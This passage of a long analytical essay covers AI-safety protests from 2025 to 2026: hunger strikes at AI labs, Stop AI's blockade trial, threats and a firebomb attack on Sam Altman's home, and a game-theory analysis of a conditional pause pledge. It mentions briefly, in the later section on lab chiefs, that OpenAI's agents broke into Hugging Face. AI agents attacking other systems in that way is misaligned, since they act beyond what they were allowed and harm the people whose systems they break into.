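Samin expected the strikes to push concern about extinction further to the margins. The critic who later partly changed their mind also worried that the strikes would make AI protest look more like Stop AI to the public. Another participant feared that the public would see the strikers as "loons".

Defenders answered that the risk of extinction first has to become a subject people can discuss seriously, and that a few people making a visible sacrifice might help. Pace partly accepted Samin's phrase "vibe-protesting", but thought the strikers' vibe was at least more accurate than cheerfulness about technological progress. He hoped most of all that the strikes would prepare people to expect large sacrifices over AI. Samin replied that organisers already know a lot about what makes movements succeed, and that campaigners could study it without going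 on hunger strike.

The mostly respectful press coverage counts against Samin's argument, but the damage he feared could be slow and hard to notice, because a politician who decides to avoid the subject would not announce it.

### Does the risk of extinction justify it?

Pace said he was willing to die to reduce the risk of extinction even by a fairly small amount, and called the mathematics "trivial". With roughly eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations, and that seems to far outweigh the harm to one person's health.

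Samin was also willing to die for a small reduction in the risk, and he said he had once knowingly risked a long prison sentence. But he thought most people who believe they face such a choice are mistaken. The calculation depends on the fast reducing the risk at all. If a strike is as likely to discredit the cause as to help it, the expected benefit is zero, however many lives are at stake. A striker also has to compare the fast with whatever else he could do in those weeks.

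By the same arithmetic, a striker might have to do far more than fast. If a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth giving one life, a striker seems to have little reason to stop after a week or thirty days. Trazzi and Shadrach did not reason this way, and they were right to set limits. A high estimate of the danger makes effective action more valuable, but it is not evidence that starving is effective. It also cannot justify imposing risks on other people, who have not agreed to bear them.

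### The same fast with two different demands

Suppose a healthy adult fasts outside one frontier lab for up to 30 days, under a doctor's supervision, and promises to eat as soon as the lab meets the demand. The health risk is the same whatever the striker demands, but the ethics and likely benefit of the strike depend on the demand.

First, if the striker demands that the lab stop building frontier models, as Reichstadter asked of Anthropic in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, the company can agree without waiting for anyone else. Its chief executive is under real pressure because he could end the fast and decides each day not to. But one person is also trying to force a huge decision that would hurt employees, customers and investors. This may be justified if the company is endangering everyone's life. But if the company is right that less careful rivals would take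 its place, the striker is using his own suffering to push it into a serious mistake.

The demand would be useful if it succeeded, even if the lab stopped only to end the hunger strike. But success is extremely unlikely, and the benefit is uncertain. In an earlier argument on Samin's page, one commenter thought that the other labs would carry on much as before if Anthropic stopped. Another replied that a company closing a multibillion-dollar business for fear of extinction would shock employees elsewhere and make the public take the danger seriously. A third guessed that delaying powerful AI by five to ten years would require Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all to stop.

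If a striker demands that every major lab pause, the chief executive of one lab cannot grant the demand, even if he agrees with everything the striker says. Blaming him for the striker's hunger would be unfair, and threatening him would be pointless. McCabe defended hunger strikers on the grounds that unjust authorities could mend their ways, but this chief executive could stop his own lab and the strike would still continue. Such a fast makes sense only as an appeal to governments, the public and all the labs at once. The Fast for Life of 1983 had the same difficulty, since no single government could meet its demand.

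Trazzi avoided this problem by asking for a conditional promise, which Hassabis could make by himself. This pressure is much easier to excuse, because Hassabis would give up almost nothing immediately and might only be stating a view he already held.

The benefit is smaller too. For example, if five major labs each had an even, independent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree would be about 3%. One lab's promise would raise it to about 6%. That first promise would be worth more if it made the other labs more likely to agree, and almost nothing if Samin is right that the companies will never all agree without the government.

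Coercion also weakens a promise more than it weakens a shutdown. Rivals will rely on a conditional promise only if they believe the person who makes it, and they have little reason to believe a chief executive who made it to end a hunger strike. A striker who wants this kind of promise should therefore persuade rather than threaten, by keeping the fast short and announcing its end date in advance. Sheremet's fast, which had a three-week limit, came closer to this than Reichstadter's.

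## Arrests, threats and office security, 2025 to April 2026

In February 2025, six months before his hunger strike at Anthropic, Guido Reichstadter and other members of Stop AI chained OpenAI's doors shut. They intended it as peaceful civil disobedience, and one of them eventually went to jail for it. Police later dealt with two far more serious cases. A co-founder of Stop AI was accused of threatening OpenAI's staff in November 2025, and a man who had posted on PauseAI's public chat server was charged with attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

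### The chained doors

The blockade took place on Saturday 22 February 2025. Sam Kirchner announced through a megaphone that OpenAI should not exist if it was building something it admitted could kill everyone. Reichstadter locked a chain across the front doors, and several protesters sat down in front of them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*, OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

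The blockade can't have delayed much work, because the offices were closed that day. It was the last in a series that began in October 2024. Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher, with trespassing and other misdemeanours. All three readily admitted blocking the doors. KQED reported that they wanted a trial to publicise their cause.

A judge also barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises. The order probably came before his hunger strike. If so, it may explain his choice of Anthropic more simply than any of the reasons Michaël Trazzi gave. On 3 December 2025 Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI. Police arrested him outside its headquarters on 4 December for allegedly violating the order, and he was still in jail without bond on 5 December. He was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, but the outcome of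 his charges is unclear.

### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. In California a defendant generally has to show that there was an emergency, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that she reasonably believed her act was necessary.

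Even a juror who shared Kaufmyn's fear of extinction could have doubted that this blockade met the test. Chaining the doors of a closed office did little to prevent the harm she feared, and the police had offered her a lawful place to protest a few steps away. She could reply that lawful protest had not stopped the companies, but the blockades had not stopped them either.

The defence also wanted Altman to testify about the dangers of AI. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served him a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national news. Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena, and the court quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The trial attracted much less interest. About 20 supporters came to a press conference before the first hearing, and Gazetteer SF was the only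 news outlet there.

Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that Mishaan said afterwards that the judge had dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of free-speech problems.

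The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and to fines and fees she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. This appears to rule out even a lawful picket at the entrance, so it could restrict her more than the jail term did. Mishaan said she would challenge the order.

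Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said that with its verdict the jury rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Chained doors can be dangerous if people are inside, but in its announcement her office mentioned nobody who was at risk that Saturday. Stop AI had predicted that the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction from AI. The conviction is weak evidence of what the jurors thought of that threat, because they could have believed Russell and still found that Kaufmyn had trespassed.

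Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* includes an August interview with Kaufmyn from jail and introduces her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had been in the same jail eight months earlier, so Kaufmyn was more likely the first to serve a sentence after a conviction. She served seven days, about half as long as many Livermore blockaders spent in custody in 1983.

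By then Stop AI was shifting its focus to San Francisco's City Hall. Kaufmyn said it was the city's legislators who needed to stop the companies. Other activists continued to break the law at OpenAI. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that police removed 13 students from the company's Washington office that August after a two-hour occupation.

### The lockdown of November 2025

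On the morning of 21 November 2025, callers told San Francisco police that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", Goldman reports. A police radio recording included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside and sent them three pictures of him. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity" but that the company was taking precautions. WIRED reports that OpenAI also told staff to take off their badges when leaving the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo.

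Stop AI published its own account the next day. It said Kirchner's erratic behaviour and statements renouncing nonviolence had made the member he assaulted fear that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group said it had told the police and the companies' security teams of its concerns. It had not thought him an immediate danger, it said, and he had accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge what he had done. But on Friday morning, members found his home unlocked and empty.

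The people who called police described a specific threat to kill people, whereas Stop AI said in its statement that it knew of no specific threat. Nobody was hurt, and no court has decided what Kirchner said or intended. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest that day, but only because he had missed a hearing in the trespassing case. He was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial began, and she asked him on a livestream to get in touch.

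Stop AI acted responsibly in telling the police and the companies, even though doing so exposed it to embarrassing publicity. It handled the end of its statement less well, telling Kirchner that, as far as it knew, he had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from", and then adding, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called this slogan inappropriate when hundreds of people had just spent a day worrying that Stop AI's co-founder might attack them, and said Kirchner should never work on AI issues again. Another reader thought the remark about crossing a line meant only that he had not yet seriously harmed anyone.

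PauseAI US condemned all violence and threats, and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. It acknowledged the protest it had organised with Kirchner in February 2024. Reporters could easily have found that connection, and a flat denial would then have looked dishonest.

### The attack of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later a man went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, according to the authorities. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the headquarters. Fortune (2026) reported that nobody was injured.

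The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and was carrying a document that encouraged others to kill AI executives and investors. Prosecutors say he admitted in the document that he had tried to kill Altman. It also included a warning about humanity's "impending extinction". If prosecutors prove that he wrote it, it will be strong evidence of his motive, but he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

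The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson, AP (2026) reported. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to The Next Web (2026).

His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of going to trial. The defence was not seeking diversion at that stage, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of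 throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and were considering whether she had helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). A request for a late checkout is very weak evidence of a plot. Two days after the fire, someone had fired a gun near Altman's property. Police arrested two people, but it was unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with him.

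### The suspect's contact with the protest groups

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack. He posted 34 messages there, and PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone organising a petition could have written the same thing, though it looks ominous after the attack.

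He had also joined Stop AI's online forum. By the group's account, he introduced himself and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with "a firm 'yes'", and he stopped posting several months before the attack.

Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Holly Elmore added that the Discord server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that he had never held an official role. These statements seem accurate, and there is no public evidence that anyone in either group encouraged him or knew what he was planning. But a group whose chat is open to non-members can truthfully say that someone who has read its messages for two years was never a member.

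His question to Stop AI was the clearest warning sign. The ban kept talk of violence off the forum, but it may also have ended the only conversation in which someone could have asked why he wanted to know. Stop AI has not said whether anyone followed up. One question from a stranger is far less alarming than what the group said it had heard about Kirchner, so it would be unfair to expect it to have called the police as it did about him.

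### Rules for lawful protests

PauseAI US already had rules meant to prevent its protests from looking threatening. Besides its nonviolence pledge, sign checks and pavement stewards, it bans exaggerated or figurative language that could be mistaken for a threat. It consults the authorities and any security staff at the site when planning protests. It says it aims to deliver "a moral message, never a threat".

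These rules can reassure employees who have to walk past a protest. They also protect the organisers, who can point to a signed agreement if a volunteer breaks the law. They can do little about someone who never attends a protest, and Moreno-Gama seems to have had contact with PauseAI only online.

Stop AI's blockades were peaceful, but an employee who finds the doors chained can't easily know that the people outside will stay peaceful. OpenAI's staff probably found Stop AI's promise of nonviolence harder to trust after November 2025, because the man in the security team's pictures was one of the people who had made it.

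### Security at the offices

OpenAI's precautions in November were a reasonable response to an alleged threat to kill its staff. But similar precautions could make lawful protest less effective if they became routine. Many protesters want to talk to employees, and employees who have been warned to hide their badges are less likely to stop and talk.

There is little sign that the lockdown stopped lawful protest. Protesters chalked the pavement outside OpenAI in February 2026, and Stop AI joined the Stop the AI Race march in March. OpenAI does not seem to have said what it changed after the April attack, so it is hard to tell whether protesters lost any access as a result.

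Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members had become anxious about being linked with the attack. A violent stranger can harm a peaceful group in this way, whatever the wider radical flank effect turns out to be.

### Whether talk of extinction invites violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of warnings about AI, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity cannot survive AI smarter than people. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence but thought she raises the stakes.

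Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and argued that ignoring people's concerns can cause resentment and, in a few cases, extremism. Fortune (2026) also noted that a much broader hostility to AI, over issues such as jobs and the environment, had been growing for years.

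That broader hostility does not explain this attack very well, because the document prosecutors describe is about extinction. Weiss-Blatt is therefore right that the content of the warnings matters. But many people have heard the warnings and done nothing violent, and if the defence is right about psychosis, illness may explain more than rhetoric does. One untested case is not enough to show which mattered more.

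Protesters can also reply that the companies use the same language. Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI pointed out on Democracy Now! that Altman and Dario Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. When Kaufmyn explained why she had blocked OpenAI's doors, she quoted Altman's description of the worst case as "lights out for all of us". This is a good answer to the charge that protesters invented the danger, but it doesn't show that such warnings are harmless. If they do radicalise people, a warning from the head of an AI company may be especially persuasive.

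The 2023 statement did not accuse anyone, but some protesters do. At Stop AI's press conference before the trial, David Krueger said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take nonviolent action. PauseAI US would probably not have allowed that phrase on a placard. Kaufmyn said from jail that technology executives know they are risking everyone's lives and do not care. Campaigners could drop such claims without weakening the case for a pause, which depends on how dangerous the technology is, not on whether its makers are wicked.

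Protesters cannot easily drop the claim that AI could cause extinction, since it is the main reason many of them protest. Before the trial, Kaufmyn said she believed there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else would do if they believed the same. Groups that ask this question need to explain why violence is the wrong answer. Besides the moral reason, they can give a practical one. By their own account of the race to build AI, killing one chief executive would not stop the other labs, and probably not his own.

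Sizemore thought the attack made Stop AI's work more important, because that work gives people "something other than violence to do". It did not keep Kirchner from violence, if the group's account of him is right, and Moreno-Gama left the group's forum after a single exchange. But these two cases are poor evidence against her view, because nobody hears about the people who might have turned violent but joined a picket instead.

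## The demand that every lab chief pledge to pause if the others do

During his hunger strike in September 2025, Michaël Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to promise publicly that Google DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major lab did. Within a year, hundreds of people were marching to ask every lab chief for the same promise. By December 2026, Hassabis and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all spoken in favour of slowing down, but none seems to have made the pledge.

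### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied.

He then described an old dream of an international laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre, where the best scientists would take the last steps towards AGI together. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or "even the West" would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange and quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who called Hassabis's answer "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected all his competitors to agree soon.

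Dario Amodei was also at Davos, where, according to Stop The AI Race (2026), he told an audience that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. The group also quotes him as arguing that he could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. In an essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he complained that during 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

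### The London march and Anthropic's new policy

On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people, by the organisers' count, marched from OpenAI's London office to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms of current AI products, and several other organisations. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI.

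The marchers cited Hassabis's answer and called on the other chiefs to back a pause too, which they described as a first step towards binding international regulation. Their demand was looser than Trazzi's, because a chief executive can support a pause in principle without promising to take part in one.

Four days before the march, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, from September 2023, required the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Critics said Anthropic had abandoned its promise to pause in the new version.

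The texts support a more limited criticism. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and several of the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations. It still provides for delaying development, but mainly if Anthropic believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. People who thought Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself to stop were right that the company now promises less, but they were wrong about the old policy, though Anthropic had helped to create that impression.

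The revision also made it more natural to ask Anthropic for the conditional pledge, because the company had become less willing to say it would stop alone.

### The San Francisco marches

On 21 March Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The change of policy gave the group another reason to start at Anthropic, but the organisers' announcement did not mention it. The organisers presented the march as the next step after Hassabis's answer in Davos, and asked Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman to match his answer.

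The organisers counted nearly 200 marchers. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" outside Anthropic, where the march began. Both figures could be right if people joined along the way. Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI."

The march on 11 July went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Thirteen groups helped organise it, and the writer Scott Alexander expected about half the marchers to come from the AI safety community and half from other groups, such as opponents of data centres. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) puts the crowd in the "low hundreds", and the highest estimate is about 400. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) gives no exact number. Sloan guessed that most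 of the fans at a baseball game the march passed would agree with the marchers more than with the AI companies.

Little record seems to exist of how employees along these routes responded. All three marches took place on Saturdays, when few people would have been at work. Trazzi planned his September march on San Francisco's City Hall for a Thursday morning and invited employees to join as it passed OpenAI and Anthropic.

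Employees gave their clearest public response to the idea of slowing down together later in July, when more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," Axios reported. Nothing connects the signatures to the march two or three weeks earlier. The signatories were asking the US government to act, whereas the marchers wanted a promise from the signatories' bosses.

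### A game with two labs

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* names race dynamics as one reason there is no pause yet. A simple game-theory model shows when a promise to pause could end the race.

Suppose there are only two labs, and each decides once whether to pause or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a lab, counting both profit and safety. Lab A's number comes first.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
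|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Lab A expects Lab B to pause, it does better by pausing (4) than by racing (3). If it expects Lab B to race, it should race too, since racing gets it 2 and pausing alone gets it 0. Both labs would prefer a joint pause, but they can get stuck in a race because neither wants to stop first.

A pledge to pause can end the race if both labs believe it. If Lab A thinks there is a probability *p* that Lab B will pause, pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. If pledges give both labs that much confidence, both will pause, and neither will then gain by going back on its word, so the pledge will hold without a contract or a fine.

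This gets harder as the number of labs grows. Suppose Lab A has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the pause by racing. Pausing would be worthwhile for Lab A only if it thought each rival was slightly more than 90% likely to pause.

The promise may also be hard to believe. A lab that secretly plans to race still wants its rival to pause, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. It would make the same promise as an honest lab, so others learn little from the promise alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games of this kind in 1990.

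Now suppose that a lab gets 5 if it races while the other pauses. Racing is then better whatever the other lab does, so both labs race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it, because a lab does better by racing even when it is certain that the other will pause.

In this version the pledge holds only if it is binding and someone can verify it. Suppose a lab that secretly races loses 2 points if inspectors catch it. Cheating is then worth an average of 5 points minus twice the chance of getting caught, so a lab does better by keeping the pledge only if that chance is more than half. Deterring a lab from cheating takes both inspectors and a penalty.

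The right numbers depend mainly on what would happen to a lab that raced alone. If it would probably build something it could not control, even 3 is too high. If it would get a safe AGI and most of the profits, 5 may be too low. The lab chiefs have warned about extinction, which suggests a low number, but they have invested as if the number were high.

People who think these warnings are mistaken would also change the other numbers. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group at Georgia Tech, says it has published research challenging the claim that recursive self-improvement will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. Someone who agrees with that research may not think a joint pause is any better than a joint race, and would then see no use for the pledge.

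But a pause might hurt the companies less than they fear. Sloan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who often argues that businesses and researchers could spend decades finding uses for existing models.

### What the pledge leaves open

According to Sloan, the July marchers demanded that the chief of every major lab commit to pausing "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Several parts of the demand are unclear.

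"Does the same" could mean that the other labs pause or that their chiefs make the same commitment. On the first reading, every chief could make the promise and keep developing AI while waiting for the others to stop, without breaking it. On the second, the pause would begin as soon as the last chief committed. Trazzi's remark to Campbell fits the second reading better, but a start date would remove the doubt.

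The group also does not define a major lab. Its March announcement referred to "every other lab in the world", which would let any start-up block a pause. Limiting the pledge to major labs is more realistic but leaves hard cases such as Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told The New York Times that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web. His refusal would release everyone else from the pledge if Meta counts as a major lab, but if it doesn't, Meta could catch up while the others paused. Anthropic's phrase, developers "at or near the frontier", allows the list to change, though someone would still have to decide who is on it.

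China is the most common objection. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, according to Axios. This is a strong argument against an American pause but not against the conditional pledge, because no American lab would have to stop until its Chinese rivals did. The more serious problem is that a pledge that includes China may never take effect. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down, and the organisers do not seem to have explained how they would persuade Chinese labs to agree.

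Amodei has proposed that companies in democratic countries slow down together without waiting for China, but by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. They could start sooner this way, but if the lead is only a few months, they would not gain much time for safety research.

The word "credibly" raises the question of how anyone would check. In March, Stop the AI Race said it wanted independent auditors to ensure compliance. Anthropic acknowledged in a June blog post that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, Gizmodo reported. In a photo caption, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* suggests that frontier AI's reliance on massive computing infrastructure would also complicate monitoring. Under PauseAI's treaty proposal, inspectors could use that infrastructure to monitor labs by tracking chips and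 electricity. A huge data centre is hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Auditors would also need to know what the labs had agreed to stop. "Frontier model development" clearly covers the largest training runs, but it might cover smaller experiments too, or using existing models to design better ones. A pause that still let AI design its successors would not address what worries Trazzi most. The pledge also doesn't specify when the pause would end.

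Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver to let the companies coordinate. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that they have nobody to ask for one in Europe. Separate public promises might be legally safer than a signed pact, but a promise that takes effect only when competitors match it looks quite similar to an agreement.

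### Whether a costless promise is worth anything

Musk's record is a reason to doubt such a pledge. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month halt on AI training, and the same year he founded xAI. The halt never happened, so his signature did not commit him to anything.

Anthropic's policy gives a different reason for caution. Its original promise could have been expensive to keep, and the company weakened it before it required the company to stop. A conditional pledge might last longer because it requires less of the company, but a chief executive could also revise it.

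Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a broader complaint about the chiefs who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web. The game explains why a sincere chief might not want to stop alone, but not why he would refuse to pledge to stop if the others did.

A public promise would still have some value. Each time a rival agreed, journalists and employees could ask about it, as PauseAI asked about Google's Seoul commitments, and a chief executive who refused to honour it would have to explain why. But this would help much more with a lab that feared being left behind than with one that wanted to win whatever the consequences.

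### Where each chief stands

Hassabis came closest to the pledge in his answer at Davos. In July 2026 he went further on government oversight. He called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and said the labs could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light, Semafor reported. This proposal would be easier to carry out than a promise that depends on the whole world taking part, but it would lead to a slowdown only after someone had found a danger. Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) that Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August. His departure weakened any promise he might make for the lab.

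Anthropic came close to making the pledge in its blog post of 4 June. It said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and promised to help build systems for checking that others had stopped. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Sloan thought this was very close in spirit to the marchers' demand, while Gizmodo called it "halfhearted". Trazzi rightly objected that expecting to do something is not the same as committing to it. But Anthropic was clearer than the marchers about the need for verification.

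On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. In his view current models are a "gold mine" for such research, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

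1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators could become the auditors the marchers wanted, at least in companies that let them in. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the essay did not make the pledge. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

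Altman moved in the same direction over the summer. In June, OpenAI had argued for a different approach from Anthropic's, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. On 11 September, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. This was close to a conditional pledge, but it did not commit OpenAI to slowing down.

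The next day, Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. In an interview with Oreskovic for *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026), he suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon.

Musk responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, noted that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres. Musk did not say in that post what his own company would do. Hassabis wrote the same evening that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", though the details needed work.

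Some people were skeptical of these statements. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. A pause that freezes the companies' positions hurts the leader less than its rivals. That is a good reason for outsiders to write the rules, but it doesn't show that a pause is a bad idea.

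Ten days before Amodei's essay, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wanted something similar. In an appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, they called on all the frontier labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

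### Did the protesters influence the chiefs?

Stop the AI Race suggested in its March announcement that protests had influenced Hassabis's answer at Davos. "Public pressure works," the organisers wrote, immediately after describing the answer. The timing fits, since Trazzi had released his documentary about the London hunger strike less than two weeks before Hassabis spoke. But Hassabis was answering a question from Chang, a journalist, and said he had long held the CERN idea. The protest may have influenced her question more than his answer, though there seems to be no public record of where she got the idea for it.

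Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in September: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He didn't cite the protests as a reason. The two events are enough to explain the change, although an executive might not want to admit that protesters had influenced him. Berkowitz also pointed to panic about doom scenarios, the unpopularity of data centres and the approaching congressional elections. The marches may have contributed to the public mood, but there is no direct evidence that they led to any chief's statement.

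Trazzi seems to have become less confident that persuading the chiefs would be enough. In March his group celebrated Hassabis's answer, but by July he was complaining that the chiefs' statements were not commitments. By September he was also appealing to San Francisco's city government. If the city enforced a pause, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop there while Google DeepMind carried on in London, the kind of one-sided pause the conditional pledge was meant to avoid.

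## The Anthropic share offering and the second hunger strike, autumn 2026

Anthropic prepared to go public while Stop the AI Race was pressing the heads of the AI labs for a joint promise. Trading began on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. The offering gave protesters a fixed date, press attention, and a legal document in which Anthropic described the dangers of its own work. Four days after trading began, Elliot Callender started the second hunger strike outside the company's San Francisco headquarters.

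### The "Freeze AI Now" rallies

The first large protest of the autumn took place on 20 October, when activists across 50 US cities and college campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules for it. The protest was not about Anthropic in particular. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), about two dozen of the activists stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

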